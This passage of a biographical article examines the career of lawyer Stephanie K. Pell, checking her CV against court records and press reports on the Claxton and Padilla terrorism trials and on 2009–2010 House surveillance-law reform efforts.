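# Stephanie K. Pell: career as federal prosecutor, congressional counsel, West Point scholar, Brookings fellow and Lawfare editor

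## Education and posts held, from her CV and official biographies

Stephanie K. Pell is an American lawyer who works on surveillance, privacy and cybersecurity. She is a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington, D.C., and an affiliate scholar at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Brookings listed these two posts as current in September 2026. The July 2026 masthead of Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, lists her as a contributing editor. Earlier she was a federal prosecutor in Miami and Washington, a lawyer for the House Judiciary Committee, and a professor at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point.

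Brookings and Lawfare are separate organizations that share some staff. Brookings covers all areas of public policy, and its online directory, *Experts*, lists more than 250 experts. Pell belongs to the Center for Technology Innovation, which is part of Brookings' Governance Studies program. Lawfare started as a blog in 2010 and now describes itself as a non-profit multimedia publication, with podcasts as well as articles. The Lawfare Institute publishes it in cooperation with Brookings, and Lawfare's editor in chief, Benjamin Wittes, is also a senior fellow in Governance Studies.

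The order and dates of Pell's posts come almost entirely from Pell herself. The Brookings website has a nine-page CV that she prepared in February 2024 and an older version, Pell (2021), from about the time she arrived at Brookings. The two agree on every date between 1995 and 2014, but differ by a month on when she left West Point (September 2021 in the older version, August in the newer).

Pell's CV is good evidence of her employers, titles and dates, which former colleagues could easily contradict, and of her articles and reported appeals, which readers can look up. It is weaker evidence of how large a part she played in any of the work. Pell writes that she was "lead or co-counsel" in 11 jury trials, without saying which she led, whereas Brookings and the Stanford Center for Internet and Society both call her a lead prosecutor in her two big terrorism cases. Only court records and trial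 reporting can show who did what. The official biographies are not independent confirmation, because the Stanford text, the Brookings page and an undated Lawfare biography, *Stephanie Pell*, share long runs of wording. They probably go back to one original, which Pell most likely supplied.

### Education

Pell earned all three of her degrees at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. She completed a B.A. in English literature and speech communication in 1991, with highest honors and membership in Phi Beta Kappa, and an M.A. in speech communication in 1992. For the M.A. she wrote a feminist analysis of Arthur Miller's play *Playing for Time*, and she designed and taught an undergraduate course in speech writing and public speaking. She received her J.D. in 1995 and joined the North Carolina bar that year, the only bar membership she lists. From 1997 to 2008 she taught courtroom technique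 for the National Institute for Trial Advocacy in Louisiana, Florida and Canada.

As a law student, she spent the summers of 1993 and 1994 in Geneva as an intern with the United Nations High Commissioner for Refugees, where she did research for a database of refugee law and evaluated data for a report on the care of women traumatized in war zones. In 1995 she published a comment in one of the university's law journals on Canada's guidelines for asylum claims based on gender persecution. She concluded in the subtitle that the United States had "no reason to fear an onslaught of asylum claims." That August she became a lawyer for the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) in Miami, representing the government in immigration proceedings. She was hired through the Honors Program, which the Justice Department uses to recruit new law graduates.

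### The sequence of posts

These are the posts and dates in the CV of February 2024.

| Dates | Post | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Summers 1993 and 1994 | Intern | UN High Commissioner for Refugees, Geneva |
| Aug. 1995 – Feb. 1998 | Assistant District Counsel | INS, Miami |
| Aug. 1996 – Feb. 1998 | Special Assistant U.S. Attorney | Southern District of Florida, Miami |
| Feb. 1998 – Nov. 2002 | Assistant U.S. Attorney | Southern District of Florida, Miami |
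| Nov. 2002 – Oct. 2007 | Trial Attorney | Counterterrorism Section, Justice Department, Washington |
| Oct. 2007 – Apr. 2008 | Counsel to the Assistant Attorney General (detail) | National Security Division, Justice Department |
| Apr. 2008 – July 2009 | Senior Counsel to the Deputy Attorney General (detail) | Justice Department |
| July 2009 – Dec. 2010 | Counsel (detail) | House Judiciary Committee |
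| June 2011 – July 2014 | Consultant | SKP Strategies, LLC, Washington |
| Oct. 2012 – present | Affiliate Scholar | Stanford Center for Internet and Society |
| July 2014 – July 2020 | Assistant Professor and Cyber Ethics Fellow | West Point |
| Aug. 2020 – Aug. 2021 | Associate Professor and Cyber Ethics Fellow, with tenure | West Point |
| Oct. 2021 – present (as of Feb. 2024) | Fellow; Senior Editor | Brookings; Lawfare |

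An Assistant U.S. Attorney is a federal prosecutor in one of the regional U.S. Attorney's Offices. Pell seems to have reached that post after the INS lent her to prosecutors, a common arrangement for agency lawyers. Her "special" appointment of 1996 overlaps with her INS job by eighteen months, and she worked on criminal immigration cases.

From February 1998 she was a regular member of the office, handling cases of health care fraud, public corruption, narcotics and terrorism. She investigated a South Florida hospital for multimillion-dollar fraud in its cost reports, and physicians and equipment companies for kickbacks. In *United States v. Cook*, she won the conviction of a Broward County corrections officer for drug conspiracy after a three-year investigation and an 11-day trial.

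She also argued before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In *United States v. Lozano* (1998), she defended a sentencing enhancement against a claim that it violated the constitutional ban on retroactive punishment. *United States v. Edwards* (1999) concerned whether the evidence could support a narcotics conviction based on constructive possession, meaning control over drugs the defendant was not physically holding. The trial of the IRA gun smugglers in *United States v. Claxton* also took place during her Miami years.

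In November 2002 she moved to the Counterterrorism Section, the Justice Department unit in Washington that prosecutes terrorism cases around the country. There she worked on the prosecution of José Padilla, a U.S. citizen whom the government had earlier held as an enemy combatant. Pell places the section in the National Security Division for her whole time there, but Congress created that division only in 2006. Before then the section belonged to the Criminal Division.

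Pell also did a good deal of teaching abroad. In 2004 she taught Indonesian police and prosecutors in Bangkok how to build terrorism cases, advised legislators in El Salvador who were preparing an anti-terrorism law, and returned to Bangkok to train delegations from four Asian countries on fraudulent charities. In July 2005 she spoke to police in Dubai about evidence in cash-smuggling cases. Around the same time she lectured American foreign service officers on where terrorist groups get their money.

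### Adviser at the Justice Department, 2007–2009

Pell's last three posts before she left the Justice Department were all details, which are temporary assignments to other offices. She remained a career Justice Department lawyer throughout.

On her first detail, which began in October 2007, Pell worked in the front office of the National Security Division as counsel to the Assistant Attorney General who ran it. She advised on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which governs intelligence surveillance, and on the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for foreign interests to register and disclose it. Her work also covered Bureau of Prisons programs. Congress was then debating the bill that became the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. Pell does not claim to have worked on the bill, and her description of the job is too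 general to show that she did.

She is more specific about another duty, negotiating with intelligence agencies over the use of classified information in criminal prosecutions. A prosecutor wants evidence that a jury can hear and has to disclose certain material to the defense, while the agency that collected the information wants to protect its sources and methods. They must agree on what the agency will declassify and where a summary might do instead. If they fail, the prosecutor may have to drop a charge. Pell had just spent five years trying such cases when she took on these negotiations.

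In April 2008 she moved up to the office of the Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-ranking official. For fifteen months she advised the deputy on national security and criminal matters, sometimes represented the deputy, and helped oversee the FBI and other parts of the department. She stayed through the change from the Bush to the Obama administration in January 2009, as a career employee, unlike a political appointee, can expect to do. Pell names no particular matter from these months, perhaps because of confidentiality, so this part of her career is the hardest to check from outside.

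In July 2009 she left for her third detail, at the House Judiciary Committee. There she was lead counsel on reform of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA), the 1986 law on how investigators obtain communications and related data, and on the PATRIOT Act reauthorization, Congress's decision on expiring surveillance powers.

### How long she was a prosecutor

Brookings, Stanford and Lawfare all say Pell spent over fourteen years as a federal prosecutor. If a prosecutor is a lawyer who brings criminal cases, the dates she gives add up to eleven years and two months, from August 1996, when she took up criminal immigration cases, to October 2007, when she left the Counterterrorism Section. The total is nine years and eight months without the special appointment that she combined with her INS job.

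The two advisory details raise the longer total to twelve years and eleven months. It passes fourteen years only with the seventeen months at the House, which bring it to fourteen years and four months. The first year at the INS was not prosecution, and even if it counted, August 1995 to July 2009 would be just under fourteen years.

"Over fourteen years" is a fair description of Pell's Justice Department employment from her first prosecution onward, since she kept her career post throughout, but she spent about eleven of those years prosecuting. The biographies name the two advisory jobs as part of her time as a prosecutor. However, they also present the House job as a separate item, so a reader who adds it to the fourteen years counts those seventeen months twice. The same passage omits the Counterterrorism Section, where she spent nearly five years and prosecuted her best-known case, though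 Brookings includes it in a list of past positions further down the page.

### Consulting, Palantir and West Point

Pell lists no post for the first five months of 2011 and does not give the month she formally left the Justice Department. In June 2011 she began consulting through SKP Strategies on legislation and policy in communications privacy, including electronic surveillance, data retention, cloud computing and location services. She does not name her clients. She has been affiliated with Stanford since October 2012, alongside every job she has held since then.

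In November 2013, while still a consultant, Pell joined the Advisory Council on Privacy and Civil Liberties at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to intelligence agencies and police departments. This is relevant to readers of her work on surveillance because some of Palantir's customers are agencies whose powers she writes about. Both versions of her CV list the position as current, so she held it until at least February 2024.

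It is unclear whether she still holds her position on the council. Brookings does not list it among her current or past positions, but the same page also omits her consulting firm and her years at the INS, so the omission proves little. The council may well have continued. According to an undated profile of the head of Palantir's privacy team, *Courtney Bowman*, published by the technology policy think tank ITIF, the team regularly consults the council's members, but the profile does not list their names.

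West Point hired her in July 2014, with a joint appointment to the Army Cyber Institute and the Department of English and Philosophy, and promoted her to associate professor with tenure in August 2020. The Stanford biography still lists her as an assistant professor at West Point, so it was probably written before her promotion. She left about a year after receiving tenure to join Brookings and Lawfare.

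### The end of the Lawfare editorship

Many sources up to the spring of 2024 identify Pell as a senior editor at Lawfare. Swain (2022) gave her that title in *Stephanie Pell Q&A*, which announced a question-and-answer session for subscribers. Pell, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) also used it in *Jim Dempsey and John Carlin on U.S. Cybersecurity Law and Policy*, the page for a podcast episode of April 8. The latest clear instance is a Lawfare podcast about a new law on data brokers, which she recorded after President Biden signed it on April 24, 2024.

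A year later, Pell was listed without a Lawfare title. On April 7, 2025, she and Scott Anderson, another Brookings fellow, appeared on a podcast about officials who had discussed an attack on Yemen over a messaging app. The transcript, Brookings' *"Signalgate" and the use of commercial apps in government* (2025), lists Anderson's Brookings title and his Lawfare titles, general counsel and senior editor, but lists Pell with only her Brookings title. The host, Nicol Turner Lee, introduced them in the same way, and mentioned Pell's old post at West Point but no post at Lawfare. An omission is usually weak evidence that someone has left a post, but this one is stronger than most because Anderson's Lawfare titles were included.

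One later author note, however, still lists Pell as a senior editor. It appears under *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado 2026), which Lawfare published on March 6, 2026. But the note repeats, word for word, the biography that Lawfare attached to Swain's announcement four years earlier, so it is more likely old text that nobody had updated than a statement of her position in March 2026.

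By July 2026 Pell was clearly no longer a senior editor at Lawfare. Brookings had moved the post to her past positions, and Lawfare's team page listed ten senior editors without her. She was still a contributing editor, and she and Richard Salgado, a former Google lawyer, had edited the papers in Lawfare's *Installing Updates to ECPA*, a series for the fortieth anniversary of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. No public notice gives the date of the change or the reason for it. It happened between late April 2024 and July 2026, probably in the first year of that period, judging by the April 2025 podcast.

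## Terrorism trials in Florida, from court records and press reports

Pell's two big terrorism cases, *United States v. Claxton* and *United States v. Padilla*, went to trial in South Florida seven years apart. In both, the government charged the defendants with material support for terrorism. Section 2339A of the federal criminal code (reproduced in Open Casebook's *Terrorism and Piracy*) makes it a crime to give money, weapons, people or other help while knowing or intending that someone will use it for one of a list of violent crimes, including conspiring in the United States to murder, kidnap or maim people abroad. Prosecutors do not have to show that the help went to an organization the government has designated as terrorist. That mattered in *Claxton* because the State Department had taken the IRA off its list of active terrorist organizations.

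### United States v. Claxton

In July 1999 federal agents arrested four people on suspicion of buying guns in South Florida and mailing them across the Atlantic in parcels of toys and electronic equipment. Prosecutors described Conor Claxton, from Belfast, as the ringleader. They said Anthony Smyth, a car salesman who had moved from Belfast to Florida, and Siobhan Browne, originally from County Cork, bought the weapons, while Martin Mullan, from County Antrim, bought the packaging and toys. The authorities intercepted 23 packages in England, Dublin, Galway and New York.

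Patrick Markey reported in the Irish Echo that the indictment charged all four with material support, conspiring to murder and maim people in Northern Ireland, and weapons offenses. The murder conspiracy charge could bring a life sentence. Browne pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in March 2000, and the three men went on trial that spring before Judge Wilkie Ferguson.

Pell presented the government's case to the jury on the opening day. According to The Irish Times' *Weapons sent in post for murder in North, jury told*, she said Claxton had admitted after his arrest that he belonged to the Provisional IRA and that "higher-ups" had sent him to get guns. She said the money for more than 100 weapons came "entirely from Belfast" and that nobody had bought them "to kill rabbits." She also said Claxton had lost faith in the Northern Ireland peace process. The defense lawyers called the reference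 to the peace process inflammatory and asked for a mistrial. Ferguson, who had said he did not want a political trial, refused.

The indictment did not mention the IRA, so Pell also had to connect the defendants to it. The Irish Times' *Links to IRA far from clear as gun-running trial opens in Florida* gives her main points. Robert Flint, a former IRA gun-runner given immunity, would testify that Claxton met him in a San Francisco bar with a note signed "Seamus." Pell identified the writer as Seamus Moley, one of four IRA men convicted over a plot to buy a Stinger missile. She said that a car with Northern Irish plates had come to collect guns from the Galway address of Claxton's girlfriend, and that investigators had traced the car to a woman living with another convicted IRA arms buyer. There was also an IRA key ring in Claxton's car. The article was sceptical of these links, but Claxton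 later told the court that he had been in the IRA for eight years and was on an arms-buying mission.

The jury convicted the three men of conspiring to send the guns and of numerous counts of illegally buying or mailing them. *Three Irishmen convicted of gun-running by Florida jury*, published in The Irish Times the next day, reported that the jury acquitted them of conspiracy to murder and maim. The newspaper's *Irish arms smugglers jailed in US* reported that they were also acquitted of material support. The jurors' reasons are not known, but Richard Scruggs, the chief prosecutor, guessed that the IRA's recent offer to put its weapons beyond use had influenced them. Claxton's lawyer, Fred Haddad, complained that the judge had cut short a defense of political justification, which he considered his best argument.

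Ferguson sentenced Claxton to four years and eight months in prison, and Mullan and Smyth to three years each. He said they deserved longer terms but that the federal sentencing guidelines bound him. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) gives Claxton's sentence as 65 months, nine more than the newspapers reported. Its account is probably less reliable, since it also puts the arrests in 2000 instead of 1999.

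These reports do not fit the summary in Pell's CV. Pell writes that the trial ended in convictions for smuggling guns for the IRA "and other terrorism related charges," and on the next line that it was the first case to charge section 2339A. A reader would naturally conclude that the jury convicted the men under that section, but it acquitted them of that charge. Her wording is defensible only if the gun counts themselves are "terrorism related" because the guns were for the IRA. The Brookings biography avoids this problem by mentioning no charges, but it describes the defendants as smuggling weapons "into Belfast." The packages in the trial reports went to other places, and Mullan's lawyer maintained that no guns or bullets had reached Northern Ireland.

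The biography's description of Pell as "a lead prosecutor" is also generous, since the press named Scruggs as chief prosecutor. He had argued at the bail hearing and spoke for the government after the verdict. Markey and Falvella-Garraty reported that he told a Belfast television program that the evidence pointed to approval from the IRA's highest level, a claim the White House said the FBI had not confirmed. *Undercurrents*, a column in the local weekly New Times Broward-Palm Beach, accused him of going "over the top" by adding the terrorism charges. Pell argued those charges to the jury, but none of this coverage attributes to her the decision to bring them. "Co-counsel" seems the fairer description, though she gave the opening statement and was not a minor member of the team.

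### Padilla's detention and indictment

By the time of her next major terrorism trial, that of José Padilla, Pell had moved to the Counterterrorism Section in Washington. Padilla was an American citizen and former Chicago gang member who had converted to Islam. FBI agents arrested him at Chicago's O'Hare airport in May 2002, when he returned from several years abroad. Attorney General John Ashcroft accused him of plotting to set off a "dirty bomb," a device that spreads radioactive material. In June President Bush declared him an enemy combatant, and the military held him without charge for three and a half years in a Navy jail in South Carolina.

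*National Security Case Studies* (Reagan 2010), a survey for the federal courts' research agency, covers the litigation over Padilla's detention. Judge Michael Mukasey in New York ruled that the president could hold Padilla, but that Padilla had to be able to consult a lawyer to challenge the grounds. An appeals court found the detention unlawful. In June 2004 the Supreme Court reversed that decision because the challenge should have been filed in South Carolina. Padilla's lawyer filed again there, won before the trial judge, and lost on appeal in September 2005.

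In November 2005, while Padilla was asking the Supreme Court to review that loss, the government indicted him in Miami. It added him to an existing case against Adham Hassoun, a computer programmer Padilla knew from a mosque in Fort Lauderdale; Kifah Jayyousi, an engineer; and two men outside the country. The appeals judges who had just upheld his detention refused to approve his transfer out of military custody. They noted that the new charges were "considerably different from, and less serious than," the acts for which the military had held him. The Supreme Court allowed the transfer in January 2006.

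The indictment contained no dirty bomb charge, and Reagan, who interviewed the trial judge, Marcia Cooke, writes that the issue never came up in the Miami case. Padilla faced three counts, which Chief Judge Dubina (2011), in *United States of America versus Kifah Wael Jayyousi*, sets out in the later appeal:

1. Conspiracy in the United States to murder, kidnap or maim people overseas.
2. Conspiracy to provide material support for that violence.
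3. Actually providing the support.

The government did not have to prove that Padilla had hurt anyone. On the third count, for instance, it had to prove he knew he was supporting fighters who murdered, maimed or kidnapped to establish Islamic states. It argued that he had supported them by offering himself as a recruit.

Only the first count carried a possible life sentence. Cooke dismissed it in August 2006, ruling that it charged the same offense as other counts, but the Eleventh Circuit restored it before trial.

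### The competency hearing

Padilla's lawyers argued that his treatment in the brig amounted to torture and had left him unfit to stand trial. Two defense experts diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder. Rodolfo Buigas, a federal Bureau of Prisons psychologist, found anxiety and a personality disorder but considered him otherwise fit. Buigas had spoken to officials at the brig, so Cooke called three of them to the hearing in February 2007. She let the defense ask them only about what they had told him.

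Pell made the objections when Michael Caruso, a public defender, questioned Sanford Seymour, the brig's technical director. The Los Angeles Times article *New light on Padilla's treatment* reported that Seymour met each question with a long silence while he waited for her to object, which she did at least a dozen times. When Cooke told him to answer, he often said he had no specific recollection or gave a cryptic reply.

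Some facts about Padilla's confinement still emerged. The brig staff had covered both windows of his cell, and only they could switch on the light. They took away his Koran for periods Seymour did not specify. Padilla had little human contact, and Seymour had seen him weeping a couple of times. Seymour also said he had told Buigas, "I know of no physical abuse that occurred."

This is the most detailed press account of Pell at work in the Padilla case. Her objections helped keep the questioning narrow, and readers who think the public should have learned more about the brig may fault her for that. But Cooke had already set the limit, and prosecutors ordinarily object to questions that go past it. Cooke evidently overruled some of the objections, since she directed Seymour to answer. The episode is evidence of how Pell conducted a hearing, but it does not connect her with Padilla's treatment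 in the brig, which the military controlled.

Cooke found Padilla competent on February 28. She reasoned in part that he must have given his lawyers information for their detailed motion about the alleged abuse. She left the truth of the allegations "for another day," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Padilla is fit to stand trial, judge rules*. The defense had also moved to dismiss the case for "outrageous government conduct." Cooke later denied that motion because the conditions in the brig had no bearing on the crimes in the indictment.

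### The trial and its evidence

Jury selection began on April 16, 2007. Cooke had ruled that the prosecutors could mention the September 11 attacks but could not suggest that the defendants were connected to them. The Washington Times (2007) described a "somewhat heated exchange" about this between the judge and John Shipley, one of Pell's colleagues.

Wiretaps made up most of the government's evidence. The Associated Press reported in The Washington Times (2007) that the government had intercepted more than 300,000 calls and that prosecutors were offering 123 of them to the jury. The appeals court later gave the total as 150,000. Padilla spoke on only seven of the calls. FBI agent John Kavanaugh told jurors that the speakers used a code in which "football" and "tourism" meant jihad, "sneakers" meant support, and "married" meant martyred. The case therefore depended heavily on whether the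 jury accepted his interpretation of innocent-sounding conversations.

The strongest evidence against Padilla himself was a "mujahideen identification form," dated July 2000, which prosecutors said was an application to an al-Qaeda training camp. Padilla's fingerprints were on the front and back, and the applicant's date of birth matched the one in his passport. A CIA officer, testifying in disguise, said an Afghan source had brought him the form, in a blue binder, from an office in Kandahar that Arabs had used. Another witness, Yahya Goba, who had attended such a camp, described filling out paperwork under an alias and training with firearms and explosives, and said that no humanitarian work took place there.

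The defendants said they had sent only humanitarian aid to oppressed Muslims and had never meant to support violence. On August 16, 2007, after about 11 hours of deliberation, the jury convicted all three men on every count. One juror thought Padilla was by far the least important of the three, as the headline of ABA Journal's *Padilla a 'Small Pawn,' Juror Says* indicates.

*Jose Padilla and Co-Defendants Convicted of Conspiracy to Murder Individuals Overseas* (2007), the press release on the verdict from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Florida, credits four prosecutors. Shipley, Russell Killinger and Brian Frazier were Assistant U.S. Attorneys in Miami, and Pell was a trial attorney from the Counterterrorism Section. The release does not rank them or specify which witnesses each one questioned. Pell was clearly one of the principal trial lawyers, so the Brookings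 description has better support here than in Claxton, but the whole team shares credit for the verdict.

### The sentences of January 2008

The first page of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Transcript of Sentencing Proceedings* (2008) lists Pell as an Assistant U.S. Attorney at the Miami office, although according to her CV she had left that office more than five years earlier. The CV is almost certainly right, because the Miami office had listed her under the Counterterrorism Section when it announced the verdict. The court reporter probably gave all four prosecutors the same title and address. By the sentencing on January 22, 2008, Pell had moved to her first advisory post at the Justice Department. She attended, but the transcript records no words from her. Killinger and Shipley spoke for the government.

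The prosecution wanted life imprisonment for all three defendants, and the advisory guidelines recommended at least 30 years. Cooke called the crimes very serious, but pointed out that the defendants had not plotted to harm anyone inside the United States and that the government had identified no victims. She sentenced Padilla to 208 months (17 years and four months), Hassoun to 188 months and Jayyousi to 152 months.

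The judge also considered Padilla's treatment in the brig when sentencing him, over the government's objection. She found that the military had kept him in solitary confinement without a mattress, books, a clock or visits, and had subjected him to extreme noise and temperature changes. She stood by her ruling that this treatment was irrelevant to his guilt, but considered it harsh enough to count toward his sentence. She also observed that when the government first detained him in 2002, it already had the intercepted calls, which made up much of the evidence that convicted him in 2007.

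### The Attorney General's Award

In October 2008 the Justice Department gave the Padilla trial team its highest award, the Attorney General's Award for Exceptional Service. *Attorney General Mukasey Honors Padilla Trial Team and Medicare Strike Force Attorneys* (2008), the announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Florida, names 12 recipients: Pell, six lawyers and three support staff from the Miami office, and two FBI agents. It praises their "unprecedented determination and courage" over five years. Michael Mukasey, who presented the award as attorney general, had ruled on Padilla's detention as a judge in 2002.

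In her CV, Pell quotes Mukasey as saying that the team "cemented a new prosecutorial model in terrorism cases." The press release contains almost the same sentence, but not as a quotation from him. He may well have said it at the ceremony. The release does not explain what was new about the model. Presumably, the new element was winning a conviction in an ordinary court against a man the government had first held as a combatant, without relying on what he had told military interrogators.

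### The appeal and the new sentence

The Eleventh Circuit upheld all the convictions in September 2011, by two votes to one. Dubina wrote for the majority that the court had never accepted "outrageous government conduct" as a defense. Even if it did, he reasoned, the misconduct would have to relate to the crime itself, for example by drawing the defendant into it, and Padilla complained of mistreatment after his crimes were complete. The dissenting judge, Rosemary Barkett, agreed on this point. The court therefore did not decide whether the military had tortured Padilla, only that his claim was not grounds for dismissing the indictment.

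Barkett disagreed about the evidence and the sentence. She thought Cooke should not have let Kavanaugh interpret the calls, because he had no firsthand knowledge of them and had not qualified as an expert. She viewed his testimony as a disguised closing argument for the government. She also believed the FBI had questioned Padilla in custody at the airport without first advising him of his rights.

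The majority found Padilla's sentence too low. It held that Cooke had given too little weight to his criminal record and to the danger he might pose after al-Qaeda training, and had compared him with defendants whose cases were different. It accepted that harsh conditions before trial can justify a shorter sentence, but not one this short. In an earlier case, the court had approved a reduction of two and a half years for a man who spent five years locked in his cell for 23 hours a day. Padilla's sentence was more than 12 years below the guideline minimum, and Dubina attributed most of the difference to his time in the brig. That is debatable, since Cooke had assigned the same offense level to Hassoun, who was never held there.

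In 2014 Cooke resentenced Padilla to 21 years, still nine years below the guideline minimum. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Jose Padilla Re-Sentenced to 21 Years in Prison for Conspiracy to Murder* lists three prosecutors for the resentencing. Of the three, only Frazier had been on the trial team. Pell had left the department by then.

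## Surveillance law, from the congressional record and her reform proposals

When Pell joined the House Judiciary Committee's Democratic staff in July 2009, on loan from the Justice Department, two surveillance laws needed attention. Three intelligence powers were due to expire on December 31, and ECPA, the electronic communications law, dated from 1986, before the web existed.

### The bill on the expiring powers

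All three powers were amendments to FISA. A roving wiretap lets investigators keep following a target who changes phones, without their having to return to court for each new number. An order under section 215 of the PATRIOT Act compels a business to hand over records or other "tangible things." The 2004 "lone wolf" provision allows surveillance of a foreigner preparing an act of terrorism, even without evidence linking that person to any group or government.

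On October 20, 2009, House Judiciary Committee chairman John Conyers and subcommittee chairmen Jerrold Nadler and Bobby Scott introduced H.R. 3845, the USA PATRIOT Amendments Act. The committee's summary, reproduced in emptywheel's *House Judiciary Committee to Propose PATRIOT and FISA Reforms* (2009), describes a stricter bill than the one the committee approved two weeks later. The committee's formal report to the House, *USA PATRIOT Amendments Act of 2009* (2009), gives the approved text and the reasons for it.

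| Power | Bill as introduced | Bill as approved |
|---|---|---|
| Roving wiretaps | A single, identifiable target | A foreign power, its agent or "a specific individual" as target |
| Section 215 orders | Specific and articulable facts showing relevance | The facts and circumstances behind the applicant's belief in relevance |
| Records of what people borrow or buy to read | No access | Access on specific and articulable facts |
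| National security letters | Specific and articulable facts | The same |
| Lone wolf surveillance | Expires | Expires |

The roving wiretap rule addressed a gap in FISA. Investigators who did not know a target's name could give the court a description instead, and with roving authority they did not have to specify every phone in advance. An order might therefore identify neither a specific person nor a specific phone, and agents could listen to several unrelated people who fit the description. The bill required a description precise enough for a judge to distinguish the target from other people who might use the same phone. But the committee added that this wording was "not intended to change current practice," so the new safeguard was probably modest.

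The dispute over section 215 was about how much the government should have to show to obtain records. Existing law required facts giving reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an investigation, and it presumed relevance for some records, such as those of a person in contact with a suspected foreign agent. The "specific and articulable facts" standard is more demanding, though still short of the probable cause needed for a search warrant. It requires an investigator to point to particular facts about the case and explain why they justify the request.

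The committee voted 19 to 12 for an amendment by Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, that dropped that requirement for most section 215 orders. The amendment also removed the presumption of relevance. The committee kept the stricter standard for national security letters, which are demands for records that the FBI issues without going to a judge. It reasoned that section 215 orders needed less protection because a court reviewed them. That reasoning is only partly convincing, because a judge who found the legal standard met had to grant the order, so a low standard limited what the review could achieve.

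The third part of Schiff's amendment required the president to report on whether certain operations under section 215 could better protect civil liberties. The committee wrote only that some orders supported "sensitive intelligence collections," and it had held a classified hearing a week before the vote. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, revealed that the agency had been using section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The bulk collection was almost certainly one of the operations the committee had in mind, and members may have softened the general standard partly to avoid disrupting it.

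Lamar Smith, the committee's senior Republican, objected that the bill would "expand terrorist rights." In the House Judiciary Committee's *Markup of H.R. 3845, USA PATRIOT Amendments Act of 2009* (2009), the transcript of the first day's debate, he pointed out that the Obama administration wanted all three powers renewed. Conyers answered that the government had never used the lone wolf power and could seek an ordinary criminal wiretap against anyone it covered. Smith replied that criminal wiretaps risked exposing intelligence methods at trial. His amendment to keep the power failed on a 15–15 tie, with Democrats Schiff and Mike Quigley voting for it. Pell was thus working for a majority that disagreed with her own department about keeping the lone wolf power.

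The sponsors lost a less prominent provision on pen registers, which record the numbers a phone dials, and trap-and-trace devices, which record the numbers that call it. The bill would have made police show specific facts before using these devices in ordinary criminal cases. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Continued Markup of H.R. 3845, USA PATRIOT Amendments Act of 2009* (2009), Dan Lungren, a California Republican, complained that this would affect every police force in the country and that the committee had held no hearing on it. Schiff then moved to remove the provision, and the committee agreed.

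The sources disagree on the final committee vote of November 5. The committee reported a voice vote, but the digital rights group EFF (2009) gave the result as 16 to 10, and the Center for Effective Government's *House Judiciary Committee Approves Strong PATRIOT Act Reform* gave the same totals and called it a party-line vote. The committee's report contains a 16 to 10 roll call, but lists it under an amendment by Darrell Issa, a California Republican, on searches with delayed notice. Every Democrat who voted was in favor and every Republican, including Issa, was against. Issa is unlikely to have opposed his own amendment, so the committee probably listed the roll call for the whole bill under the amendment by mistake.

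### What Congress enacted instead

The House never voted on H.R. 3845. After months of debate, Congress extended all three powers unchanged for a year, as EPIC's *PATRIOT Act Extension?* reported on March 1, 2010. Henning and Liu (2010), in *Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Set to Expire*, gave the new expiry date as February 28, 2011. By then Pell had left the committee.

In May 2011 Congress extended the powers again, to June 1, 2015, according to LegiScan's *US SB990* (2011). Even the lone wolf provision survived. Judged by what became law, the bill failed completely. Republican opposition was only part of the main obstacle, since a Democratic administration had asked for renewal and Democrats controlled both chambers in early 2010.

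### The 2010 hearings on ECPA

Nadler's subcommittee on the Constitution began work on ECPA in May 2010. The best guide to the reformers' case is Dempsey (2010), in *Electronic Communications Privacy Act Reform*. James Dempsey was a vice president of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group that had led nearly three years of talks among technology companies, privacy groups and lawyers. The resulting coalition, Digital Due Process, included Google, Microsoft, AT&T and the American Civil Liberties Union.

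Dempsey explained how an old assumption had weakened legal protection for email. In 1986 people downloaded their messages and providers deleted their own copies. Congress thought no provider would keep an email longer than six months, so it required a warrant only for messages up to 180 days old. After that, investigators could use a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval. By 2010 people were leaving years of email on their providers' computers. Those messages could lose their warrant protection after 180 days, while copies on the owner's home computer kept it. The Justice Department went further, arguing that the protection ended as soon as the user sent or opened the message.

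The coalition agreed on four changes:

1. A warrant for private communications, whatever their age or place of storage.
2. A warrant for the location of a phone, past or future.
3. A real decision by a judge before police use a pen register or trap-and-trace device. Under existing law, the judge had to approve any request in which the government certified that the information was relevant.
4. Subpoenas only for particular people or accounts, not for everyone who had visited a website.

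The third proposal reopened the committee's recent argument over H.R. 3845. At the first hearing, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act Reform* (2010), Jim Sensenbrenner, the subcommittee's senior Republican, who had written the original PATRIOT Act, reminded his colleagues of that defeat. He said that associations of prosecutors, sheriffs, police officers and police chiefs had all opposed a higher standard, and that nobody had yet heard from law enforcement on the coalition's ideas.

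A second hearing covered phone location, and a third, in September, covered cloud computing. The third included witnesses from the New York State Police and a Chicago anti-drug program. In the House Judiciary Committee's *ECPA Reform and the Revolution in Cloud Computing* (2010), Trent Franks, an Arizona Republican, gave the strongest practical objection to requiring a warrant for everything in the cloud. He argued that police often lack probable cause early in an investigation and use less protected records to establish it. If they needed a warrant for those records too, some investigations might never start. He also said he knew of no police practice that had discouraged people from storing data online.

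Franks's objection is stronger against some of the coalition's proposals than others. Dempsey wanted to keep subpoenas for basic subscriber details and lesser court orders for other records, so police would still have had ways to build a case. They would have lost warrantless access to old messages and, where judges had allowed it, to location data, both among the most revealing records a company holds.

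Nadler had hoped to pass a reform that year, but Dempsey had asked the subcommittee not to rush and said the coalition was not yet urging a bill. In December 2010, Pell's last month at the committee, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email. The Congress ended without changing ECPA, and Republicans took control of the House in January 2011.

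### How much of this was Pell's work

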